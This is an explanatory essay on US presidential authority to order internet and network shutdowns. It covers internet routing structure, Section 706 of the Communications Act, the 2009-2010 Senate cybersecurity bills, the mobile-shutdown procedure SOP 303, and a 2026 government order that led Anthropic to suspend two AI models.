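# Presidential power to shut down the internet in the United States: why the proposals stalled and what they mean for AI law

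## What a government order to shut down a network would involve

Shutdown power is a government's legal authority to order a network, service or AI model switched off or cut back. Americans have argued since 2009 about how much of this power the president should have, first over privately owned computer networks and more recently over AI.

In June 2010 three senators introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president order emergency measures on the country's most vital private computer systems. Critics said it would give the president an "internet kill switch", according to *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously that month, but the full Senate never voted on it.

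On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), by the policy analyst Martijn Rasser. The department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again sooner, on June 26, Fortune (2026) reported.

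One letter was enough in the second case because Anthropic's models run on servers that the company controls or rents, so it can cut off access to them. No single operator can do this for the whole internet.

### How the US internet fits together

The internet is a collection of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, that pass traffic to one another. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) puts the worldwide number at about 74,000, including home broadband providers, mobile carriers, cloud companies and the internal networks of ordinary businesses. NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026), a survey of the routes visible from one observation point, counted 78,898 on July 20, 2026. About 67,500 of these were end points that carried no traffic for other networks, and the remaining 11,400 or so did carry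 it.

IPinfo's *United States* lists 32,325 network numbers in the country. The number of separate owners is smaller, since Amazon, Verizon and the Defense Department each hold more than one. Most of the routers, cables and servers are private property, as the law professor David Opderbeck points out in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power*. A president who wants a network switched off must therefore get its owner to do it.

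Networks learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router at the edge of each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and which networks the traffic would cross on the way. The neighbours compare the announcements they receive, choose a best path to each block and make announcements of their own. Each network sets its own policy for choosing, and most prefer routes learned from their customers or routes that cross fewer networks. When a link fails or an operator cuts it, the router withdraws the route, and its neighbours switch to the next best path they know. No central office issues the routes, so there is no master copy that an official could order deleted.

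Traffic is much more concentrated than you would expect from the number of networks. A few large carriers connect thousands of smaller networks to the rest of the world. *Networks*, a listing maintained by Hurricane Electric, one of those carriers, shows 6,666 direct links to other networks for Cogent and 6,568 for Level 3. Each has more than 240,000 routes, out of about a million in the global table. Links alone are a poor guide to importance, since Valve, a video-game company, has nearly as many as Level 3 but announces 43 routes. Households also depend on a few companies. The telecoms consultancy Analysys Mason (2025) expected a round of mergers to leave the smaller operators with just over 14% of fixed broadband connections, or nearly 20 million lines.

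Networks also meet at internet exchange points, where many operators plug into shared equipment and swap traffic directly. These vary a lot in size. The directory in Internet Society's *United States of America* includes one in Phoenix with four members and one in Albuquerque with twelve. In the early 2000s the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described carriers interconnecting inside shared buildings called carrier hotels, and found that most providers' networks had the most circuits between New York and Washington. These findings are more than twenty years old and describe nothing that amounts to an off switch, but they show that some buildings matter far more than others.

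How hard it is to disconnect a country from the internet depends largely on how many companies link it to the outside. James Cowie, then chief technology officer of the network-monitoring firm Renesys, counted these companies in a 2012 Gizmodo article, *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?* He treated the count as a rough estimate of how many phone calls or court orders a government would need. In 61 countries, including Syria, only one or two companies provided the link, and a blackout would have been almost trivial. Egypt had fewer than ten, and its government still took several days to find the last connections during the 2011 uprising. The United States was one of about 32 countries with more than 40, a group that Cowie called "extremely resistant" to disconnection.

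Cutting connections at the border would also leave much of the internet working inside the country. The Internet Society reports that 93% of the thousand websites Americans visit most can be reached through a server or cache in the United States. In his committee statement, even Senator Joseph Lieberman, the 2010 bill's chief sponsor, left open whether a kill switch was technically feasible (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*).

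### What an order could still do

The network has no single off switch, so shutting down all of it would be harder than shutting down part of it. The companies that run the equipment would have to carry out an order, and they could do so in several quite different ways.

Carriers can drop routes. If a carrier stops announcing a customer's addresses, other networks soon can't reach the customer through that carrier. This takes a small business with one provider offline, but a bank with three providers stays up until all three comply, so an official has to identify and reach every provider to isolate a well-connected target. Critics of the 2010 bill had this kind of instruction in mind when they said the president could order operators to disconnect parts of the internet (Internet Governance Project, 2010).

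Carriers can also block particular traffic without changing routes. A router can discard everything addressed to one machine, and filtering equipment can block only traffic that matches a signature, a pattern of data that marks a known attack. This is a far smaller intrusion, but its effects can still spread. BGP has no built-in check that a network is entitled to announce the addresses it claims. In February 2008 Pakistan ordered its providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to the site. The announcement leaked abroad through a larger carrier, other networks accepted it, and YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

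Mobile service is easier to cut by place. Each phone connects to a nearby radio site, and the carrier can turn off the sites that serve a tunnel, a stadium or a city district. In August 2011, BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, switched off the equipment that carried mobile signals in some of its underground stations to hamper a protest. Such a cut affects everyone nearby as well as the people it is aimed at, including anyone who needs to call an ambulance.

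The most direct order would tell internet providers to stop operating. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a briefing from the Office of Rep. Eshoo on a bill to restrict the president's powers, says the internet is decentralized and can't be "shut down", but that ordering providers to cease operations indefinitely would have much the same effect for the public. On Analysys Mason's figures, orders to the handful of largest companies would reach about 86% of fixed broadband lines. Cowie wrote in 2012 that closing the large providers could badly damage American connectivity, even though many paths to the outside would survive. Government offices, universities and companies with their own links might be barely affected, while most homes lost their connection.

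An order can also affect people it doesn't cover. The June 2026 letter covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concluded that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. A network operator that cannot separate the traffic an order covers from other traffic must likewise block both to be sure of complying.

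### Levels of compulsion

Most of what governments do about computer security is much milder than any of this. From lightest to heaviest, the levels are:

| Level | What the government does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Publishes good practice that a company may follow or ignore without legal penalty | A health agency recommends an amount of weekly exercise |
| Information sharing | Passes on warnings and invites companies to do the same | Police tell shopkeepers about a forged banknote and ask them to call if they see one |
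| Reporting duty | Requires a company to tell the authorities when a certain thing happens | A doctor must notify the health department of a measles case |
| Performance requirement | Fixes the result by law and leaves the method to the company | A fire door must hold back flames for an hour, whatever its maker builds it from |
| Directive to a sector | Gives listed operators a binding instruction, usually without the normal public rulemaking | An aviation regulator tells every airline with a certain aircraft to inspect one part before the next flight |
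| Emergency order to a named operator | Tells one company to do something at once | A health inspector closes one restaurant's kitchen tonight |
| General closure or takeover | Shuts a whole class of services, or runs them itself | US officials grounded civil aviation on September 11, 2001 |

Command authority is the power to tell a private operator what to do immediately, with a penalty for refusal. The weakest measure that qualifies is a directive. A performance requirement is also binding, and a company that misses it may be fined, but the company has time to prepare and chooses how to comply. A reporting duty requires a company to report an attack but leaves it free to handle the attack as it likes. An agency directive that asks only for incident reports is a borderline case, but it counts as a reporting duty, whatever its title, because it doesn't tell the company how to run its system.

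The weakness of the lighter levels is that they depend on voluntary adoption, as routing security shows. Engineers have built a partial remedy for false routes like Pakistan's. The holder of an address block signs a record of which network may announce it, and routers elsewhere can reject announcements that contradict the record. The White House roadmap urged every network operator to adopt this system but attached no penalty. In 2024 about 70% of routes originating in Europe had valid records, and North America was well behind. One reason the roadmap gives is that the harm from bad routing often falls on someone other than the operator who would have to pay for the fix. By July 2026, on NSRC's count, about two-thirds of routes in the global table had valid records. Voluntary adoption can therefore achieve a lot, but slowly, and it leaves gaps that no one has the power to close by a given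 date.

The 2010 bill combined voluntary information sharing with breach reports, performance requirements and emergency orders, and it expressly ruled out a takeover, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010). Because a single law can combine such different measures, the label "kill switch" is a poor guide to what a bill does. Its effect depends on which operators it covers, what officials can tell them to do, and for how long.

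### Bills, statutes and executive orders

The power to command private companies normally has to come from an act of Congress. A member introduces a bill, and the chamber sends it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee may hold hearings and rewrite the text before it votes to report the bill for debate. Any senator can keep a debate going, so a contested bill usually needs cloture, a vote of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, before a simple majority can pass it. The House of Representatives must pass identical text. The president then signs the bill into law or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must start again. The 2010 bill reached the Senate's calendar on December 15 of that year. ProPublica's *S.3480*, a log of the bill's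 progress, lists no later step, and that Congress ended less than three weeks afterwards.

The president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress. The order binds federal agencies, which must carry it out with the powers and money they already have, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. An executive order cannot create a new power over private companies. That power must come from a statute or the Constitution. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's order directing his commerce secretary to take over the nation's steel mills to head off a strike. In February 2026, the Court likewise threw out tariffs that the Trump administration had based on an emergency-powers statute. Rasser takes that ruling as a warning that Congress should clearly authorize any AI regulation the executive wants to impose.

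The legal argument in an emergency therefore depends on laws Congress has already passed. For communications networks, the main candidate is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the president war and emergency powers over radio and wire communications. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind.

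## War powers over radio, telephone and telegraph, 1912 to 2008

The oldest part of this power concerns radio. The Radio Act of 1912 required anyone who ran a transmitter to hold a federal licence. Each licence allowed the president, in time of war, public peril or disaster, to close the station or let the government use it in return for fair payment. A historical note in the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, records these terms. During the First World War, Woodrow Wilson used the act to put every radio station in the country under the Navy, according to Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013).

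The act did not cover telephone and telegraph lines, so Wilson asked Congress for power over them. A joint resolution of July 16, 1918 allowed him to supervise or take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system until peace was made. He signed a proclamation six days later, and at midnight on July 31 the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, took control of every telephone and telegraph system in the country. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) reprints the resolution and the proclamation. Under federal control, managers and staff kept their jobs, the companies operated under their own names, and shareholders continued to receive their regular dividends unless Burleson ordered otherwise.

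Burleson also set prices, and South Dakota sued over telephone rates for calls within the state. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919) the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that the resolution gave the president complete control of the lines, including rates. The justices also held that courts could not review a complaint that the president had abused a power Congress had given him, as Matthew Conaty, a former FCC lawyer, points out in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. When a cable company sued, a federal court in New York likewise declined to examine Wilson's purposes. Conaty notes that most of the case law on these powers is now over a century old.

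The government returned the telephone and telegraph lines in 1919, and its wartime authority over them lapsed, but the power over radio remained. The Radio Act of 1927 added a threat of war and "other national emergency" to the conditions for using it, and the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), kept that wording. Congress renumbered the provision from Section 606 to Section 706 in 1984, but the U.S. Code still lists it under 606, so writers use both numbers.

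The 1934 section gave the president much less power over wire lines than over radio. In wartime he could give defence messages priority on any carrier and use troops to stop anyone obstructing communications by force, but he could not close or take over a wire facility. On December 18, 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House committee reported a bill to add that power. It argued mainly that the government might need to act quickly, because several thousand independent telephone companies controlled their own lines and the Army or Navy might need one before anyone could negotiate a contract. It also argued that wire and radio worked as a single system, since one message might travel over both, so controlling only one would leave the other open. The committee said it did not doubt the large companies' willingness to cooperate and that no agency planned to run the communications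 system in general. The amendment became law on January 26, 1942.

Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power in an order of December 10, 1941, which let a defence board assign radio frequencies and facilities to the military but forbade it to take over or close a station unless this was essential to national defence and the conduct of the war. Harry Truman abolished the board in 1947. In 1951 Congress extended the radio power to devices that an enemy could use for navigation, and added criminal penalties. Since then Section 706 has mostly appeared in contingency plans. *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025), by a telecommunications lawyer, describes it as "rarely (if ever) invoked".

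### What the text allows

Four clauses of the section give the president powers, and the conditions for using them differ considerably. The current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*.

| Clause | When it applies | What the president may do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Order carriers to put essential defence messages first | With the war, or sooner if the president chooses |
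| (b) Obstruction | Obstructing communications by force is a crime during any such war | Use the armed forces to stop the obstruction | The crime exists only in wartime |
| (c) Radio | After a proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Suspend FCC rules, close stations, remove equipment, or place stations under a government department | No fixed end |
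| (d) Wire | After a proclamation of a state or threat of war involving the United States | The same, for wire facilities | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

A hurricane or a pandemic could therefore trigger the radio clause but not the wire clause. The clauses also differ in duration. A president may suspend radio rules for as long as he sees fit, but the law lets Congress set an earlier end date for the wire powers by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature. That limit probably no longer works, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot override the executive without presenting a measure to the president. Congress would most likely need to pass a new statute, with enough votes to override a veto if the president objected.

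The president does not have to notify Congress before issuing an order, as Jessica Rosenworcel, who sat on the FCC, pointed out in a speech covered in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does require a president who declares a national emergency to inform Congress promptly and to name the statutes he intends to use. An old emergency declared for some other reason is therefore not enough to invoke the radio clause. But emergencies last nearly ten years on average, according to *Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021), which counted 35 in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

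The president decides how much the government owes a company for using its equipment. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. However, the statute provides this payment for "use or control" and does not clearly cover a company that the government simply closes. Such a company would probably have to argue that the closure was a taking of its property under the Fifth Amendment.

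A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, which is trivial for a large carrier. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for acting with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so managers have more to fear than the company does. Section 706 thus confers full command authority. Once the president has issued the necessary proclamation, a standing executive order delegates the day-to-day exercise of these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

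### The case that Section 706 reaches the internet

The section doesn't mention computers. People who believe it covers the internet argue that internet links are "wire communication", that the companies running them operate a "facility or station", and that a serious cyber attack amounts to a "threat of war". West, a lawyer at US Cyber Command writing in a personal capacity, observed that most scholars had reached this conclusion, but thought they had done so hastily. In West's view, the president lacks "clear and assured power" to force a shutdown alone.

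The wording on wire communication is the easiest to satisfy. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* defines it as the sending of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection, along with the equipment and services that receive, forward and deliver them. A router passing data down a fibre-optic cable fits that definition well.

The doubt comes from limits on the FCC's own power. Since 1996 federal law has distinguished a "telecommunications service", which the FCC can regulate much like a telephone company, from an "information service", over which it has far less power. Opderbeck quotes a 2009 review in which the FCC admitted that its authority over information services was not clearly defined. Section 706 bars the president from making any change to FCC rules that the FCC could not make itself. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that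 broadband is an information service. A president would therefore have few FCC rules to suspend for internet providers, but the wire clause's most drastic power, to close a wire facility, does not depend on an FCC rule.

In a 2013 article, Opderbeck warned that the wider the FCC's authority over the internet, the stronger the claim that the president's emergency powers extended to the internet too. This created a conflict for supporters of net neutrality, the principle that providers should not interfere with the services and content on their networks. They wanted the FCC to have wide authority, but many of them also feared a kill switch.

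The phrase "facility or station" covers a carrier's cables and switching buildings, which are facilities in any ordinary sense. The 1941 committee report is evidence that Congress meant more than telephone and telegraph companies, because the committee's reasons for acting included the thousands of miles of wire owned by companies in other lines of business. By that reasoning, the phrase also covers a cloud company's private fibre. It is less clear whether it covers the computers at either end. The control system of a power station, for example, uses wire communication but is not obviously a facility *for* wire communication.

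The wire clause is also blunt. It lets the president close a facility, remove its equipment or put it under a government department. It does not mention ordering the owner to block one kind of malicious traffic while keeping everything else running. A government lawyer could argue that the power to close includes the power to do less, or that "control" covers such an order, but the clause gives control to a department and requires compensation for the owner. The sponsors of the 2010 Senate bill later cited this gap as a reason for new legislation.

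The clause takes effect only when the president issues a proclamation, so the president is the first to decide whether a cyber attack is a "threat of war". Thompson (2011), in *Not Like an Egyptian*, considered that proclamation the only real obstacle to a government takeover, and noted that the Pentagon had just declared that a cyber attack could be an act of war. The old cases support him. The 1919 ruling left the president wide discretion, and a court during the Korean War accepted the "menace" of communist aggression as enough to justify a national emergency.

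The priority clause is worded more strictly and requires an actual war, but Conaty finds that neither the case law nor the legislative history settles what "war" means. The FCC's regulations don't settle it either, because they define a wartime emergency as a crisis that permits the use of the president's war powers. Cyber operations add to the uncertainty, since it is often hard to tell attack from defence. Conaty also notes that the Trump administration has been willing to read old statutes broadly, for example by treating a Venezuelan gang as a wartime invasion in order to deport its members. He worries that a president could slow some online platforms by giving others priority. He suggests tying "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on committing troops to combat, and giving affected companies quick access to an appeals court.

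Even a generous reading of Section 706 would be hard to apply to most serious cyber attacks, because criminals carry them out and calling a ransomware gang a threat of war would strain the term. Courts may also examine what a statute permits more closely than whether an emergency exists. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 depended on what the emergency statute at issue authorized. A carrier that resisted an order under Section 706 would probably do better to contest the meaning of "facility" than the president's assessment of a foreign threat.

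The radio clause offers another route, and a simpler one for part of the internet. Its opening words refer to all devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", and *The Internet "Kill Switch" Debate* (Rosenzweig, 2012) reports the argument that a computer is clearly such a device. Opderbeck replies that this reading would cover anything that runs on electricity, and that the clause must mean equipment the government already regulates. The text supports him, because the broad phrase governs the suspension of FCC rules. The power to close applies only to radio stations and to devices that could guide navigation from more than five miles away, so it does not cover a laptop.

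A mobile phone mast, however, is a licensed radio transmitter. According to West, about 75% of Americans connected to the internet by mobile wireless in late 2017. A president could cut that service after proclaiming a disaster or other national emergency, without any threat of war. I think the government's legal position is strongest for mobile service, weaker for closing wired networks during a confrontation with another state, and weakest for telling a power company how to run its computers.

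Rosenworcel acknowledged that Section 706 "has not been directly applied to the internet". Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, thought both sides had plausible arguments about whether it could be, and expected any attempt to end up in court. Wheeler (2024) argued in *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters* that Congress may need to specify when and how a president can use these powers, which some members had tried to do in 2020.

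### Constitutional limits

If Section 706 covers an order to shut down the internet, the president starts from a strong constitutional position. In the 1952 steel mills case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Thompson places a Section 706 order in the first category. But if a court decided that the section covers only telephones and radio, the president would have to rely on Congress's silence or on the role of commander in chief. Jackson rejected that role as a basis for running private industry, though he left open what a president might do if an invasion were imminent.

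A company could also argue that Congress handed over too much of its lawmaking power, but Opderbeck thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court requires only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the president, and it has struck down just two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent online material and refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, which has a long history of government supervision. The government therefore can't assume that the looser limits on regulating radio and television apply online. Even a restriction that applies regardless of what people say must not burden much more speech than its purpose requires. Disconnecting one infected network during an attack might pass that test, but cutting off a city to disrupt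 a protest almost certainly would not. Court review may still come too late, because a court that rules after the order has taken effect can only restore a service that people have already lost.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government's best-known plan for cutting service, Standard Operating Procedure 303, covers mobile phones and is meant to stop anyone from using one to set off a bomb. After the London bombings of July 2005, US authorities shut off mobile service in four road tunnels serving Manhattan without warning the carriers or the public. Telecommunications executives who advised the president recommended an orderly process, and the government adopted the procedure in March 2006.

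A state's homeland security adviser or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security sends a request to the National Coordinating Center, an office where government and carriers work together. The centre checks that the request is genuine, asks a set of questions to establish whether a shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. The area can be as small as a tunnel or as large as a metropolitan region. A similar process restores service.

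The department describes the process as voluntary, so the procedure does not by itself give it authority to command carriers. It is unclear which law would apply if a carrier refused. The radio clause of Section 706 is the obvious candidate, but it requires a presidential proclamation, and the people who can start a request rank far below the president.

EPIC asked for the full text in July 2012, including the questions. The department first replied that it could not find such a document, then found it and released a version with most of the contents blacked out. EPIC sued, and in November 2013 a federal district judge ordered disclosure. The department had relied on an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger "any individual", and the judge held that it had to identify the people at risk more specifically.

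In February 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision. It accepted the department's argument that someone who knew the procedure could impersonate an official and get a network switched back on, or switched off when rescuers needed it. The court held that the government need not name a potential victim in advance, since anyone near an unexploded bomb would be at risk. It sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the department could release any more of the text. The security concern is reasonable for passwords and verification steps, but less convincing for the criteria that justify a shutdown, which the public would need to see to judge whether officials were using the plan properly.

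### Draft orders for a president to sign

Even less is public about presidential emergency action documents. These are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance for a president to sign in a crisis. The practice dates from the Eisenhower administration's planning for nuclear war. The government has never published one, and there is no public evidence that any president has signed one.

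Outsiders' knowledge comes from references in budget requests and old files, many of which have been collected by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. Early drafts provided for censorship, detaining people whom officials considered dangerous, and suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. In 2022 the center published records from George W. Bush's presidential library indicating that his administration had reviewed the drafts after the September 11 attacks, and that at least one would have put Section 706 into effect. This fits Conaty's account that Section 706 survived the Cold War in plans for nuclear conflict and that the Bush administration rediscovered it for the war on terror.

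A draft order doesn't add to the president's legal authority, but it saves time and means that government lawyers have already settled on a reading of the law. Without the text, nobody outside the government can tell whether that reading covers the internet.

### Partnership with industry, 1998 to 2008

Everyday policy on privately owned computers relied on persuasion. In 1998 Bill Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set up an FBI centre to monitor threats to critical infrastructure and coordinate the response. The directive required each federal agency to secure its own systems and called for a partnership between government and business to protect the rest.

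In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread too fast for any official to identify the right networks and order them offline. Thompson recounts that within three minutes of its release, the number of infected machines was doubling every 8.5 seconds. Slammer also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and crashed two monitoring systems. The danger was small because the plant had been out of operation for nearly a year and had an analogue backup. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but the plant's owner had not installed it. Unlike an emergency order, a binding rule on updates might have helped.

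The Bush administration published its National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace the following month. The 76-page document set five priorities: a national response system under the new Department of Homeland Security, a programme to reduce threats and weaknesses, training, the security of the government's own computers, and international cooperation. The White House stated that regulation would not be the primary means of securing cyberspace and that it expected the market to provide the main push for better security. The department would, for example, work with industry to better protect the systems that control power plants and factories, but could not require companies to make changes.

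Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, which Bush issued in December 2003, organized the partnership by industry. The Department of Homeland Security coordinated the effort, and each sector had a department that already dealt with it, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for oil and gas. These agencies were to identify the most important systems, encourage companies to share information about threats, and help them reduce risks. The directive bound the agencies but created no new power over companies.

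Electricity became an exception in January 2008, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid. Congress had given it that authority in 2005, after a major blackout. That month Bush also signed a directive creating the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. Most of the work concerned federal networks, and the plan for private infrastructure was again partnership. The directive remained classified until March 2010, nearly a year after senators introduced the first bill to give the president explicit emergency powers over private networks.

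## The Senate bills of 2009 and 2010

Late in 2008, a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, advised the next president on cybersecurity. It reported that unknown foreign intruders had broken into computers at the Departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Commerce. It called for a White House office, led by a Senate-confirmed director, to run a single national strategy. The Obama administration's Cyberspace Policy Review of early 2009 also found that nobody was in overall charge, and that it remained unclear what powers the government could use to protect privately owned critical infrastructure. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs relied on both documents when it argued for the 2010 bill.

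The legal gap became public in February 2010, when the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, staged an exercise called Cyber ShockWave. Former officials played the president's advisers during a simulated mass attack on American networks. Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton, played the attorney general and pointed out several times that no settled law determined what the president could order private companies to do, even if an attack might cause mass casualties.

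Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, also took part in the exercise. She described it to senators that June, at a hearing printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Cyber Security* (2011). She recalled Gorelick arguing that a president in a crisis would act anyway and settle matters with Congress afterwards. Senator Susan Collins replied that this is exactly how abuses arise.

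A staged crisis cannot show how likely a real one is, and the evidence of that likelihood was mixed. Senators could cite a three-week attack on Estonia's banks and ministries in 2007, and an experiment the same year in which the Department of Homeland Security destroyed a power generator by remote command. Collins also cited 1.8 billion attacks a month on the computers of Congress and federal agencies, but a number that large must have consisted mostly of automated probes. Senator Joseph Lieberman asked the department's top cyber official, Philip Reitinger, whether an attack on private infrastructure could do as much damage as a conventional military attack. Reitinger said the full scope was hard to know, but he thought serious economic damage was likely and wanted the country to prepare for the worst.

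### The Rockefeller–Snowe bill

Jay Rockefeller, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican member, introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009, S. 773, on April 1, 2009, while the Obama administration's cybersecurity review was still under way. The bill also dealt with research, training and security standards, but its emergency clause, which changed twice in a year, attracted most of the attention.

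| Version of S. 773 | What the president could do in an emergency | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009, as introduced | Order the "limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" to and from any compromised federal or critical infrastructure network, and order such networks to disconnect for national security | No time limit and no notice to Congress. The president chose which private networks counted as critical |
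| August 2009 draft | Direct the national response when a compromised network posed an immediate threat to strategic national interests | He had to find this necessary for national defence and coordinate with the industries affected |
| March 2010, committee text | Carry out response plans that government and companies had written together in advance | A report to Congress within 48 hours, and a statement that the section did not expand existing presidential powers |

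The April clause covered only traffic to and from a compromised network, so it did not let the president turn off the whole internet. But a large national carrier is also a network, and an order to stop its traffic would have cut off millions of customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

The August draft dropped the word "shutdown", so the clause sounded milder, but it was not much narrower. A president with the power to direct the response could presumably still tell a company to disconnect, and the vaguer wording would have given a court fewer specific limits to enforce against him.

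The March 2010 text no longer created a shutdown power, since the president could only put into effect plans that companies had helped to write. Its disclaimer settled less than it appeared to, because nobody could say with confidence what the existing presidential powers were. A president who believed that Section 706 already covered the internet could have gone on believing it. Three months later, Lieberman, Collins and Senator Thomas Carper proposed a shutdown power again, as Dark Reading's *Senate Bill Proposes Office Of Cyberspace Policy* reported.

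### How the Lieberman–Collins–Carper bill would have worked

Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, S. 3480, on June 10, 2010. Lieberman, an independent, chaired the homeland security committee, Collins was its senior Republican, and Carper was a Democrat. Much of the bill would have reorganized the government. It would have created the White House office that the CSIS commission had recommended, and a National Center for Cybersecurity and Communications inside the Department of Homeland Security. The center's director would have held most of the new power over companies.

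Collins justified this power when the sponsors introduced the bill, in a speech printed after Lieberman's (2010) in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*. She pointed to the financial crisis and the oil spill then under way in the Gulf of Mexico. In both cases, failures inside private companies had harmed the public.

The committee rewrote parts of the bill on June 24. Under the new version, well before any attack, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have drawn up a list of covered critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The list would have named particular systems, such as one control centre, and not whole companies.

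The bill contained no figures for a catastrophe. According to the committee's report, the department already used the phrase for a combination of factors:

- more than 2,500 prompt deaths
- more than $25 billion in economic losses in the first year
- mass evacuations lasting longer than a month
- severe damage to the nation's security capabilities

The committee expected the department to keep to a similar standard. The sponsors' fact sheet, however, said that any one of the four factors would be enough. A payment system whose failure would cost $30 billion but kill nobody would qualify on the sponsors' reading, but might not if the department required two factors.

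In ordinary times, the owner of a listed system would have had to meet performance requirements set by the director, who could not have rejected the owner's plan for lacking a particular measure. The owner would also have had to report serious breaches, certify its compliance each year, and write an emergency response plan.

The president could declare a national cyber emergency if someone was exploiting a weakness in a listed system, or was about to. He did not have to proclaim a threat of war, so an attack by criminals could qualify. He had to name the systems the emergency covered and tell their owners what the threat was.

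The president also had to notify Congress before the director imposed any measure. If that was impossible, he had to do so as soon as he could and explain the delay. The notice had to describe the threat and explain why the ordinary security requirements were not enough and what further action was necessary.

The director could then order emergency measures, which had to be the "least disruptive means feasible", taking into account effects on the wider network as well as on the system under attack. Owners had to comply immediately, and those who refused faced a civil fine. They could propose a different measure, but had to follow the order until the director approved the alternative. The bill would therefore have let the government give limited orders to owners of the listed systems, but not take the systems over.

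Each measure would have expired after 30 days unless the director confirmed in writing that it was still necessary and the president renewed the emergency. After 120 days, any further extension would have needed approval by a joint resolution of Congress, for at most another 120 days at a time. The text that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported to the Senate set out a fast procedure for this vote, with no committee referral and at most ten hours of Senate debate. The emergency powers in S. 3480 would have lapsed if Congress did nothing, whereas Congress has to act to end the president's wire powers under Section 706 early.

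Companies that obeyed received legal protection in return. Nobody could sue an owner over harm that resulted directly from carrying out an emergency order in good faith, except in cases of death, serious injury or substantial damage to a person's home. In those cases, victims or their families could still sue, but the federal government would defend the case and pay any award. In other lawsuits connected with the attack, a company that had complied would not have to pay punitive damages.

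### An attack on a power company

To see how these rules would have worked together, suppose the control centre of a regional electricity company is on the list, and intruders find a previously unknown flaw in its software that lets them send commands to substations. The company has already chosen its protections, which the director has accepted, and has filed a response plan.

Intelligence agencies warn the president that the intruders are about to cut power across several states. He declares an emergency for that control centre and notifies the company and Congress. The director tells the company to carry out its response plan and to disconnect the centre from outside networks until the software's maker has a fix.

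The company's engineers object that without the outside link they could not monitor some substations, and on a hot afternoon this might cause the blackout that everyone is trying to prevent. They offer instead to block the commands the intruders are using and to send staff to the substations. The director can accept this only if it would work at least as well as the original order. Until the director accepts, the company must keep the link closed.

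The software maker delivers a patch after ten days, and the director orders the company to install it. The emergency measures lapse on day 30 unless someone renews them. Other power companies may have the same flaw, so the director can also start work on a permanent performance requirement.

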